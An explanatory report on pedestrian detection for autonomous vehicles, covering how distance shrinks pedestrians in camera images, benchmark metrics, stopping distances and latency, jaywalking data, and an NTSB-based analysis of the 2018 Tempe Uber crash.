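# Detecting small and distant pedestrians from autonomous vehicles

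## What is a small pedestrian, and how is detection measured?

Pedestrian detection is the task of finding people in the data from a vehicle's sensors and marking where each one is. Computer vision researchers have worked on it for decades, largely because of its use in road safety. Pedestrians made up 23% of the world's traffic deaths in the World Health Organization's 2018 figures, cited in *The Adaptability and Challenges of Autonomous Vehicles to Pedestrians in Urban China* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020). People far from the vehicle are hard to detect because they cover fewer pixels in the camera image, which gives the software less to work with. A "small pedestrian" is a person who covers few pixels, whatever their actual height, so an adult 150 metres away counts as small.

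### From sensor to brake

A camera, a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) or a radar records the scene many times a second. A detector, today usually a neural network, turns each recording into a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. A tracker links the boxes from one recording to the next to work out each person's position and speed. Prediction software then extends the person's path a few seconds ahead, and a planner compares that path with the vehicle's own to decide whether to brake. Roman, Sirjue and colleagues (2026), in *One-Stage Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that the confidence scores matter as well as the boxes, since both affect how the vehicle estimates risk.

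If the detector never outputs a box for a pedestrian, the later stages can't track that person or predict their movement. A miss in a single frame does less harm, because the tracker can bridge a short gap. *Monocular Pedestrian Detection* (Enzweiler and Gavrila, 2009) compared several detectors on video from a moving car, and all of them did better when they combined evidence over time.

The importance of this chain depends on who is driving. With driver assistance, a human drives and the software helps. Pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB), for example, brakes when it predicts that the car is about to hit someone. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society's standard scale from Level 0 to Level 5, excludes emergency braking from its definition of driving automation because such braking is brief and doesn't change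 the driver's role. At Level 2, the car controls steering and speed at the same time, but the human must stay fully engaged, according to the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a rule issued by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) does the whole driving task, including avoiding crashes. SAE's (2021) chart for the general public gives a local driverless taxi as its example of Level 4. If PAEB misses a distant pedestrian, the driver may already have noticed the person, but a driverless taxi has no such backup.

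### How distance becomes pixels

The pinhole model treats a camera as a dark box with a tiny hole in the front. One ray of light from the top of a person's head and another from the soles of the feet pass through the hole and strike the sensor behind it. The rays form two triangles of the same shape. The outer one has the person's height H and distance Z as its sides. The inner one has the height of the image, h, and the gap between hole and sensor, which is the focal length f. Triangles of the same shape have equal ratios, so h / f = H / Z, and therefore:

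h = f × H / Z

With H and Z in metres and f in pixels, h is the person's pixel height. It halves when the distance doubles.

Manufacturers usually give the focal length in millimetres, or give the field of view in degrees instead. To get f in pixels, consider the ray that lands on the left or right edge of the image. It strikes the sensor half an image width from the centre, and its angle to the camera's axis is half the horizontal field of view. Hence:

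f = (image width / 2) / tan(horizontal field of view / 2)

Both formulas assume a lens that keeps straight lines straight. A fisheye lens does not, and needs a different model.

A camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 50-degree horizontal field of view has a focal length of 960 / tan 25°, or about 2,059 pixels. In its image, an adult 1.7 metres tall is 2,059 × 1.7 / 50 ≈ 70 pixels tall at 50 metres, 35 pixels at 100 metres and 18 pixels at 200 metres. A child 1.1 metres tall is 23 pixels tall at 100 metres, about the same as the adult at 155 metres.

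People are also narrow. In *Pedestrian Detection* (2012), Dollár, Wojek and colleagues measured 350,000 boxes around pedestrians in video from a car in Los Angeles and found that the typical box is 0.41 times as wide as it is tall. The adult at 100 metres therefore fits in a box of about 14 by 35 pixels, roughly 1/4,200 of a 1,920 by 1,080 image.

Many detection networks work on a reduced copy of the image to save computing time. Shrinking the example image to 640 pixels wide divides every length in it by three and reduces the focal length to 686 pixels. The adult is then 23 pixels tall at 50 metres, 12 at 100 metres and 6 at 200 metres. At 100 metres, the adult is less than 5 pixels wide. A wider lens also makes people smaller in the image, even at full resolution. A 120-degree lens in front of the same 1,920 pixels gives a focal length of 554 pixels, and the adult at 100 metres is 9 pixels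 tall.

### Where the line for "small" falls

Dollár and colleagues sorted the pedestrians in what is now known as the Caltech benchmark by pixel height into near (80 pixels or more), medium (30 to 80) and far (30 or less). About 69% of the people in the video were medium and 15% were far. They based the limits partly on this distribution and partly on human performance, since their annotators had trouble recognising pedestrians below 30 pixels.

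Driving needs also influenced the size thresholds. The Caltech camera recorded 640 by 480 pixel images with a vertical field of view of 27 degrees, which gives a focal length of about 1,000 pixels. The distance in metres to a person 1.8 metres tall is therefore about 1,800 divided by their height in pixels, so 80 pixels corresponds to 22.5 metres and 30 pixels to 60 metres. A car travelling at 55 km/h covers those distances in about 1.5 and 4 seconds. Dollár and colleagues concluded that a warning at 80 pixels may come too late for the driver and that people under 30 pixels matter less. The second conclusion depends on the speed they assumed, because a car travelling at 110 km/h covers 60 metres in about two seconds.

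The Caltech near, medium and far classes are usually summarised as under 20 metres, 20 to 60 metres, and beyond 60 metres. *Too Far to See?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) uses this summary but merges the medium and far classes, calling everyone under 80 pixels "far-scale". Its far class therefore starts at around 20 metres, so its "far" scores are measured on much easier cases than "far" scores under the original limits.

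A second definition, based on area, comes from COCO, a general collection of photographs with 80 object categories. A small object covers less than 32 × 32 pixels (1,024 pixels), a medium one up to 96 × 96, and a large one more than that. *Augmentation for small object detection* (Kisantal et al., 2019) reports that small objects make up 41% of the objects in COCO but only 1.23% of the total object area. For a pedestrian's box with the usual proportions, the 1,024-pixel limit corresponds to a height of about 50 pixels, so a pedestrian 40 pixels tall is "medium" in Caltech terms but "small" in COCO terms.

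Neither definition fixes a distance, since that depends on the camera. The table applies the formula to a 1.7-metre adult.

| Image | Focal length (pixels) | Height at 50 m | Height at 100 m | Height at 200 m | 80 pixels tall at | 30 pixels tall at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,920 pixels wide, 50° | 2,059 | 70 | 35 | 18 | 44 m | 117 m |
| The same, shrunk to 640 wide | 686 | 23 | 12 | 6 | 15 m | 39 m |
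| Caltech, 640 wide | 1,000 | 34 | 17 | 8.5 | 21 m | 57 m |

The Caltech image is as wide as the shrunken one but has a narrower field of view, so people appear larger in it. Size categories also differ between datasets. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017), a study of person detection from farm vehicles, defines "medium" as a box of 1,300 to 3,500 pixels, and those people are mostly 10 to 20 metres away. People with boxes of that size would be about 40 to 60 metres from the 1,920-pixel camera above. A detector's result on "small" pedestrians is therefore hard to convert to a distance without the focal length and the size of the network's input image.

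### Boxes and overlap

A bounding box is the rectangle that a detector draws around an object, such as one 14 pixels wide and 35 tall around the adult at 100 metres. Scoring a detector means comparing its boxes with the ones people have drawn on the test images. In the Caltech data, each partly hidden pedestrian has two labelled boxes, one around the visible part and one around the whole body, with the hidden part estimated. Scoring uses the whole-body box. A walking person's arms and legs swing, which changes the width of the box from frame to frame but hardly affects its height, so Dollár and colleagues set the width of every box to 0.41 times its height before comparing them.

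Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely two boxes match. It is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and it ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Under the common rule, a detection is correct if its IoU with a labelled box exceeds 0.5.

Suppose a detector finds the adult at 100 metres but places the box 5 pixels too far to the left. The two boxes share 9 columns of pixels and together cover 19, so the IoU is 0.47 and the detection counts as wrong, even though 5 pixels at that distance is only about 24 centimetres. At 50 metres, where the box is about 29 pixels wide, the same 5-pixel error leaves an IoU of 0.71 and the detection counts as correct. *Towards Large-Scale Small Object Detection* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) makes the same comparison for square boxes. A shift of 6 pixels both across and down cuts the IoU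 to 32.5% for a 20-pixel box, but only to 71.8% for a 70-pixel one. Benchmarks can therefore record a small pedestrian as missed when the detector found the person but placed the box slightly off, and this accounts for some of the recorded misses.

### Miss rate

The miss rate is the share of labelled pedestrians that the detector fails to find. A detector could achieve a low miss rate by drawing boxes everywhere, so researchers also report the number of false positives (boxes with no matching pedestrian) per image. Suppose 100 test images contain 140 labelled pedestrians. At a certain confidence threshold, the detector finds 98 of them and draws 10 false boxes. Its miss rate is 42 / 140, or 30%, at 0.1 false positives per image. At a lower threshold, it would find more people but also draw more false boxes.

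Each labelled pedestrian can match only one detection. The evaluation matches detections in order of confidence, starting with the highest, and counts any second box on the same person as a false positive. To reduce the curve to one number, Dollár and colleagues average the miss rate at nine points spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 false positive per image. This log-average miss rate is close to the miss rate at 0.1 false positives per image. The first version of their benchmark, in 2009, instead used the miss rate at 1 false positive per image, which is lower for the same detector, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

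At 30 frames a second, 0.1 false positives per image comes to three false boxes every second, and a car that braked for each of them would be undriveable. Real systems need either a stricter threshold or a tracker that accepts a detection only after it appears in several frames. A 30% miss rate counts misses in individual frames, so fewer than 30% of people may go entirely unnoticed. The average Caltech pedestrian stays in view for about five seconds, or some 150 frames, and the detector gets a new chance in each. These chances are not independent, though, because a person who is too small or too dim in one frame usually still is in the next.

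Benchmarks also leave out pedestrians who appear too small. In the Caltech scoring, a labelled pedestrian under 20 pixels tall counts neither as found nor as missed, so the 18-pixel adult at 200 metres would be left out. KITTI, another driving benchmark, has a minimum of 25 pixels, which the adult in the 1,920-pixel image falls below at 140 metres.

### Average precision

Average precision (AP), the usual score outside pedestrian research, combines precision and recall. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds, or 100% minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. To compute AP, evaluators rank the boxes from most to least confident, calculate precision and recall as each box is added, and average the precision over all levels of recall. Precision counts as zero at levels of recall the detector never reaches.

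For example, a detector might output five boxes for a set of images containing four pedestrians. From most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 100% when the detector finds the first and second pedestrians, and 75% when it finds the third. It never finds the fourth, so precision there counts as zero. The average precision over the full range of recall is about 69 out of 100.

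Dollár and Lin's evaluation code for COCO (2015) uses a stricter version of AP. It samples precision at 101 levels of recall for each of ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, then averages the results. The higher thresholds are hard to meet with small boxes. For the adult at 100 metres, a sideways error of just over 2 pixels fails the 0.75 threshold, and an error of less than half a pixel fails 0.95. Some papers report AP only at the 0.50 threshold, often written AP50, which is always at least as high as the averaged figure.

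AP-small is the same score for objects under 1,024 pixels in area. In COCO, it averages over all 80 categories, so a gain may come from better detection of birds or traffic lights rather than people.

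## How far ahead must a vehicle detect a pedestrian?

A vehicle has to detect a pedestrian early enough to stop before it reaches them. The distance this takes is the stopping distance, and it has two parts. While the system reacts, the vehicle keeps travelling at its original speed v, so a delay of t seconds uses up v × t metres. The vehicle then brakes. At a constant deceleration a, it takes v / a seconds to stop, and its average speed over that time is v / 2, so it covers v² / (2a) metres. Adding the two parts gives:

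d = v t + v² / (2a)

The formula takes speed in metres per second (km/h divided by 3.6). At 72 km/h, or 45 mph, a vehicle travels 20 metres a second. It travels 10 metres during a 0.5-second delay and another 29 while braking at 7 m/s², so it needs 39 metres to stop. Doubling the speed doubles the delay distance and quadruples the braking distance.

The table applies the formula with a 0.5-second delay, for hard braking at 7 m/s² and gentler braking at 2.5 m/s². The pixel heights are for a 1.7-metre adult at the unrounded distance, first in the image from the previous section's example camera and then in that image shrunk to 640 pixels wide.

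| Speed | Hard braking: distance | Pixel height (full / shrunk) | Gentler braking: distance | Pixel height (full / shrunk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 383 / 128 | 18 m | 194 / 65 |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 169 / 56 | 46 m | 77 / 26 |
| 72 km/h | 39 m | 91 / 30 | 90 m | 39 / 13 |
| 100 km/h | 69 m | 51 / 17 | 168 m | 21 / 7 |

At full resolution, a hard stop from city speed rarely depends on detecting pedestrians who appear small in the image. At 50 km/h, the adult is 169 pixels tall at the last point where the vehicle can still brake in time, about twice the 80 pixels at which Caltech's "near" class begins. Even at 100 km/h, the adult is 51 pixels tall at that point, roughly at COCO's boundary between small and medium objects.

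A vehicle must detect pedestrians while they are still small in the image if it is travelling fast, braking gently or running its network on a shrunken image. A hard stop from 100 km/h requires a detection at 17 pixels on the shrunken image, below the 20-pixel minimum in the Caltech scoring, and the gentler stop requires one at 7 pixels. Pedestrians do cross fast roads, and Wang and colleagues point out that jaywalking (crossing where or when the law does not allow it) often happens on stretches without signs or crosswalks, where speed limits are higher.

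### How long the system takes to react

Half a second is close to the delay engineers have measured on a real vehicle. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, timed a full-size car running Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving program, and found that it took an average of 522 milliseconds to go from perception to decision. Preparing the sensor data took 91 milliseconds, working out the car's own position 31, detection and tracking 281, and planning 119. The timings exclude the sensor's capture time and the brakes' response time, so the full delay is longer.

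Some runs through the software also took much longer than the average. One in twenty took more than 789 milliseconds, and one in a hundred took more than 1,037. At 100 km/h, a car covers 14.5 metres during the average delay and 29 metres during a delay of 1,037 milliseconds. Passing data between programs took up most of the average delay, at 369 milliseconds. He and Shi estimate that sharing memory between the programs would cut the average delay to 290 milliseconds, which would shorten the distance covered by 4.1 metres at 64 km/h. They made the change in only one module on the car, so the rest of the saving is a projection.

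Simpler systems are faster. *(hu)Man vs. Machine*, a 2026 study of a student-built driverless racing car, reports an end-to-end latency of 277 milliseconds. The detector and tracker in *aUToTrack* (2019), built for a self-driving competition, ran in 72 milliseconds, excluding planning and braking. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) makes more cautious assumptions, allowing up to about 0.4 seconds for classifying and tracking a new road user, and one second until the car physically responds.

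Human drivers react more slowly than most of these systems. In recordings of crashes and near-crashes from a large US study of everyday driving, drivers took 1.3 seconds to react on average, and one in ten took 2.2 seconds or more (Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow, 2025, *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design*).

Delay can do more harm than the v × t term implies. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) added delay to a network that turns sensor input directly into driving commands. With up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, the network completed more than 91% of its routes. At 200 milliseconds, it completed fewer than 9%, and collisions reached 83% to 100%. The tests covered whole routes, including steering, so the threshold does not apply to a straight-line stop.

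### How hard a car can brake

Grip between tyre and road limits how hard a vehicle can brake. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses a friction coefficient of 0.75 for dry asphalt. Multiplying that by gravitational acceleration gives about 7.4 m/s², so 7 m/s² is a realistic deceleration for a hard stop on a dry road. People brake about as hard in an emergency. The drivers Savolainen and colleagues studied averaged 6.9 m/s² in urban and low-speed settings and 6.2 m/s² in rural and high-speed ones.

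A vehicle must detect pedestrians from farther away on wet roads. *Analysis and Evaluation of Real-time and Safety Characteristics of IEEE 802.11p protocol* (2016) assumes a braking deceleration of 9 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one. At 4 m/s² with a 0.5-second delay, stopping from 100 km/h takes 110 metres instead of 69. At 110 metres, the adult is 32 pixels tall at full resolution and 11 on the shrunken image.

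The wet figure may be a little pessimistic. In a 1997 test-track study that Savolainen and colleagues summarise, drivers without anti-lock brakes who expected an obstacle braked at an average of about 4.8 m/s² on a straight wet road, against 5.2 m/s² on a dry one. But FHWA, the US federal highway agency, warns that worn tyres and poor pavement reduce grip further. For road design, the *Stopping Sight Distance* page of the Texas transport department's (TxDOT's) design manual recommends a lower rate of 3.4 m/s², which about 90% of drivers exceed and which lets them keep control of the steering on a wet surface.

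### Why the first detection must come earlier

The 0.5 seconds in the table start once the system has a detection it is ready to act on. The pedestrian must first be detected earlier than that, because trackers wait for several detections before they accept a new object. *Tracking Pedestrian Heads in Dense Crowd* (2021) gives three as the default for SORT, a simple and popular tracker. *Simple online and real-time tracking with occlusion handling* (2021) also requires detections in three successive frames. *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) requires at least five matched detections and a track at least half a second old.

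At 30 frames a second, the third frame comes 0.07 seconds after the first. At ten frames a second, the rate of the lidar on He and Shi's car, the gap is 0.2 seconds. These times hold only if the detector finds the person in every frame. Some trackers start again if it misses one. *aUToTrack*, for example, drops a new track that misses a single frame during its trial period.

*How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) estimates the delay from such misses by assuming that a detector's chance of finding a person in each frame is independent of other frames and equal to its recall. A detector with 50% recall then finds a person after two frames on average. Under the same assumption, three detections in a row take an average of 3.7 frames at 90% recall, 14 frames at 50% and 51 frames at 30%. At 30 frames a second, 51 frames last 1.7 seconds, and a car at 100 km/h travels 48 metres in that time.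 Successive frames are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why low recall on small pedestrians shortens a detector's useful range even if it finds everyone eventually.

The system also has to work out where the person is going. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. At 100 metres, someone crossing at that speed moves 33 pixels a second in the example camera's image, or about one pixel per frame. If the detector's box wobbles by two pixels from frame to frame, that hides the movement. Over half a second the person moves 16 pixels, which is enough to measure, but only 5 pixels on the shrunken image.

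Distance is harder to estimate from a single camera. The adult at 100 metres is 35 pixels tall, so a one-pixel error in the box's height shifts the estimated distance by about 3 metres. Radar avoids part of the wait for a refined estimate because it directly measures an object's speed towards or away from the sensor. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026), a study of small drones, adds a separate "decision latency" to the processing time to cover the frames in which the tracker refines its estimate before the drone reacts. Radar kept this latency small because it supplied a velocity from the first track.

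Even with a good track of a pedestrian, braking hard in traffic is risky because the car behind has to stop too. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes a set of formal rules for safe driving, which set the following distance by assuming that the front car may brake as hard as it can while the rear car responds late and brakes comfortably. For example, two cars are travelling at 50 km/h when the front one brakes at 7 m/s². If the rear one responds after a second and brakes at 3.5 m/s², it needs a gap of about 28 metres, or two seconds, to avoid a collision. If it is following more closely, a hard stop for a false detection could cause a crash, so the planner needs more certainty to brake hard than to slow down slightly.

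Brakes also take time to reach full force. *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2021) models deceleration as rising steadily to its full value over a "ramp time". This lengthens the stopping distance by nearly as much as adding half the ramp time to the delay. A half-second ramp therefore adds about 7 metres at 100 km/h.

A fuller budget might allow half a second for confirming the track, half a second for computing, and another half second for sensor capture, settling estimates and brake build-up. Some of these steps overlap in practice, so 1.5 seconds is an illustration and not a measurement. With that delay, the distances and pixel heights at the first detection become:

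| Speed | Dry road, 7 m/s²: distance | Pixel height (full / shrunk) | Wet road, 4 m/s²: distance | Pixel height (full / shrunk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 17 m | 200 / 67 | 21 m | 165 / 55 |
| 50 km/h | 35 m | 101 / 34 | 45 m | 78 / 26 |
| 72 km/h | 59 m | 60 / 20 | 80 m | 44 / 15 |
| 100 km/h | 97 m | 36 / 12 | 138 m | 25 / 8 |

In city driving, a detector working at full resolution still doesn't need to find pedestrians who are very small in the image. At 100 km/h, however, the height at which it must detect a pedestrian to allow a hard stop on a dry road falls from 51 pixels to 36, and a detector working on the shrunken image has to find a person 12 pixels tall.

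Braking slightly late still slows the car, but even a short delay can leave it moving fast when it reaches the pedestrian. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² after 0.5 seconds stops in 21 metres. If it starts braking 0.4 seconds later, it is still moving at about 32 km/h when it reaches the same point.

### Emergency stops and comfortable ones

*LRPD* (Fürst, Wasenmüller and Stricker, 2020), a paper on a long-range pedestrian detector, argues that short-range detection is enough for emergency braking, and that long-range detection helps with smooth braking and trust in the vehicle. It counts 10 to 20 metres as short range and anything beyond 30 metres as long.

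The stopping distances support the first half of the claim only at low speeds. With a 0.5-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², a car can stop within 20 metres from about 49 km/h and within 30 metres from about 62 km/h. With the 1.5-second delay, the highest speed from which it can stop within 30 metres falls to 45 km/h, or 38 km/h on a wet road. Above those speeds, an emergency stop needs what the paper defines as long-range detection. Fürst and colleagues write mainly about cities, where the claim roughly holds on dry roads for a system that reacts quickly.

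They also argue that long range improves safety because it leaves more time to make decisions and combine several frames. *Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many camera frames a second a car must process to avoid a collision, assuming that the system needs five frames to confirm an object and the car can brake at 4.9 m/s² or more. With 100 metres to the obstacle, five frames a second were enough at speeds above 25 mph. With 30 metres, the car sometimes needed 15 or more, and in some cases no frame rate could prevent the crash. The model leaves out detection errors, so it probably understates the frame rate needed for a small pedestrian whom the detector often misses.

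The second half of the claim, about smooth braking, has firmer support. Fürst and colleagues take 0.3 g, about 2.9 m/s², as comfortable and give typical city braking distances of 20 to 50 metres. The international standard for adaptive cruise control, ISO 15622, caps deceleration at 3.5 m/s², but passengers seem to prefer gentler braking. *Energy Consumption Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles via Positive Control Input Minimization* (2025) adopts a limit of 1.25 m/s² based on comfort experiments.

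In *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* (Horn, Rossner and colleagues, 2024), 36 people rode around a test track in an automated car that braked at up to 1.0 or 1.5 m/s². They rated both as comfortable, with averages above 6 out of 7, but more often called the 1.5 m/s² version "sporty" or "jerky" and said that it began braking too late. The car was slowing for curves and signs, with no pedestrians on the track, so the study is better evidence about comfort than about trust around people. Even so, the results suggest that a stop at 2.5 m/s² would feel firm rather than gentle.

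With a 0.5-second delay and braking at 1 m/s², a car needs 103 metres to stop from 50 km/h. At that distance the adult is 34 pixels tall at full resolution. From 100 km/h the car needs 400 metres, where the adult is 9 pixels tall at full resolution and 3 on the shrunken image. An automated car can't rely on a confident detection at that size, so on fast roads it has to either start slowing on weaker evidence or brake harder later.

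## What goes wrong when a pedestrian crosses unexpectedly?

The stopping distances above assume that the vehicle has detected the pedestrian and has a reason to brake. When someone crosses at an unexpected place, the vehicle can detect them too late or recognize too late that it needs to brake.

### Jaywalking and the law

"Jaywalking" is an American word for crossing a road illegally. In the slang of the early 1900s, a "jay" was a country person who didn't know how to behave in a city. Motoring groups adopted "jaywalker" in the 1910s and 1920s for campaigns to get pedestrians out of the roadway, and local bans followed.

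Several US states and cities have loosened their jaywalking laws since 2021. That year, Virginia barred police from stopping people for jaywalking alone, Nevada replaced criminal penalties with a civil fine, and Kansas City, Missouri, repealed its ordinance. Since January 2023, police in California have been allowed to stop a jaywalker only if there is an immediate danger of a collision. New York City legalised crossing away from crosswalks and against the signal in 2024. People who cross away from a crosswalk must generally still give way to cars.

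Crossing away from a crosswalk is often legal. Arizona, for example, requires pedestrians to use a marked crosswalk only between neighbouring intersections that both have traffic signals. Elsewhere in the state, they may cross if they yield to vehicles. Drivers must take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians anywhere on the road.

### How many people die this way

In 2024, 7,080 pedestrians died in US traffic, 3.9% fewer than the year before, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026). TRIP, a transport research group, reports 6,529 deaths for 2025 in *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026). The National Safety Council, using NHTSA data, reports that 75% of the 2024 deaths happened on the open road and 25% at intersections, so about 5,300 pedestrians died away from intersections.

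Not all of those people were jaywalking. Some were walking along the road or standing in it, and some crosswalks lie between intersections. Wang and colleagues cite US figures for 2017 in which improper crossing accounted for 21.2% of pedestrian deaths and ignoring a signal for 4.5%. In a 2014 poll they also cite, only 13% of Americans said they had never jaywalked.

One paper on urban China argues that vehicles must detect jaywalkers from far away, partly because speed limits are higher away from crosswalks. Drivers also don't expect pedestrians there, and people cross faster and less predictably than on a crosswalk, sometimes climbing over a fence in the middle of the road.

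The accident data behind this argument are limited. In one study of 181 pedestrian accidents, 68% of the pedestrians were jaywalking before the collision, and about 13% were on a crosswalk. Even if the 181 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. The study doesn't report how fast the cars were going or when the drivers noticed the pedestrians, so it can't show how many people earlier detection would have saved. The 68% figure also doesn't measure how risky jaywalking is, because that depends on how many people jaywalk without being hit.

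### Far away, hidden or misjudged

A sudden crossing can involve one of three failures. The pedestrian may be in plain view but too far away, and so too small in the image, for the detector to find in time. They may be close but hidden until the last moment. Or the system may detect them but predict the wrong path. Longer detection range directly addresses only the first failure.

Even where early detection helps, it has to come with a good prediction of what the pedestrian will do. With the 1.5-second delay used above, a car at 100 km/h needs 97 metres to stop on a dry road. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 3.5 seconds, while someone walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 5.6 metres. A pedestrian on course to be hit is therefore still 5.6 metres from the car's path when the car has to start reacting, perhaps on the verge or in another lane. If the detector has found them by then,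 the planner still has to predict whether they will keep walking.

A pedestrian who comes into view from behind an obstacle is usually large in the image. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h, someone who appears 1.5 seconds before impact is 21 metres away. In the example camera's full-resolution image, a 1.7-metre adult at that distance is 168 pixels tall and a 1.1-metre child is 109. When the image is shrunk to 640 pixels wide, they are still 56 and 36 pixels tall.

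The outcome depends on reaction time and speed. With the 0.5-second delay and hard braking used earlier, the car stops just short of the person, but with a one-second delay it hits them at 35 km/h. Driving more slowly makes up for a late reaction. At 40 km/h, a car with a one-second delay stops in 20 metres.

A longer-range sensor can't see around an obstacle. Suppose a camera will pass 1.5 metres to the side of a parked van, and a child is waiting behind the van, half a metre past its far end. By similar triangles, a camera 20 metres from the van's far corner can see only 1.5 × 0.5 / 20 metres, or about 4 centimetres, behind the line of the van's side where the child is. From 40 metres it can see about 2 centimetres. At either distance, the child comes into view only on stepping out.

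The child also comes into view gradually, and detectors do badly with partly hidden people. In the leading Caltech benchmark results that Wang and colleagues compiled as of October 2019, the top-ranked detector missed 5% of unobstructed pedestrians but 49% of those with 35% to 80% of the body hidden. Another top-ten detector missed 29% of that group. Newer detectors may do better, but every frame in which a detector misses a visible leg or shoulder lengthens the delay.

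### Tempe, 2018: detected early, predicted wrongly

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 SUV struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental automated driving system, which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted to the car, was driving while a human operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's recordings.

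The road was dry and had street lighting. The woman crossed where there was no crosswalk, and the nearest ones were 116 metres north and 820 metres south. The median had signs prohibiting crossing, but it also had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath.

The car's radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The table shows what happened next. The distances are calculated from the car's recorded speeds, and the first is close to the NTSB's figure of about 350 feet (107 metres).

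| Time to impact | Distance | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 110 m | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 102 m | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 82 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 76 m | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 74 to 52 m | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
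| 2.5 s | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a "goal" that depended on its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane got the goal of driving along that lane. An unknown object got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so each new label erased the evidence that the woman was walking steadily across the road.

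The system never labelled her a pedestrian. A correct label would have helped only partly, because the software assigned no crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only while the label stayed the same. According to the NTSB, the design did not include "consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The agency also linked the missing pedestrian label to the absence of a crosswalk, which would mean that her location affected both how the system classified her and where it expected her to go.

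At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified the pedestrian as a stationary object and planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it placed her fully in the SUV's path and could no longer steer around her. This counted as an emergency, which Uber defined as any situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing deceleration by more than 5 m/s² per second.

In an emergency, Uber's system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber added this "action suppression" because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. The system gave no warning when the second began. If full braking could no longer prevent the crash when the second ended, the system was designed to sound a warning and slow gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before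 the collision.

The operator had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Phone records showed a television programme streaming throughout the trip. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h) and braked only after the impact. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

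Within its braking limits, the car needed about 41 metres to stop. To stop in time, it would have had to predict the crossing at least about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software still interpreted the pedestrian as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. At 1.2 seconds before impact, stopping in time would have required braking at 8.4 m/s² or more. Braking at 7 m/s² from then could still have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph if the brakes had reached full force immediately. Real brakes take time to build up force, so the impact speed would have been higher.

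### What the Tempe crash says about range

The system first detected the pedestrian 3.4 seconds before the last moment it could have stopped the car within its own limits. Detecting an object from farther away would not have helped unless the software had also tracked its motion. Two simulations support this, though both come from companies with a stake in the result.

Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on, assuming perfect sensors. Uber had switched that braking off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no rule for handling competing commands. In the simulation, the car recognised that the woman was on a collision course at 50 metres, less than half the distance at which the real car first detected her. Volvo tried 20 variations of her speed and angle. In 17 of them the car slowed enough for her to walk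 clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph.

Uber reran the crash with software from September 2018, which treated mid-block crossing as a possible goal and kept an object's past positions when its label changed. In the rerun, the software labelled the woman a pedestrian at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact, which prevented the crash. Uber knew the details of the crash when it changed the software, so the result shows that the fault could be fixed, but not how well the software would handle other pedestrians.

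It is less clear from the crash whether better long-range sensing would have helped. More detail at 100 metres might have produced a correct, stable label sooner. But the labels were still changing at 28 metres, where an adult would be about 125 pixels tall in the example camera's image, so small size can't explain all the label changes.

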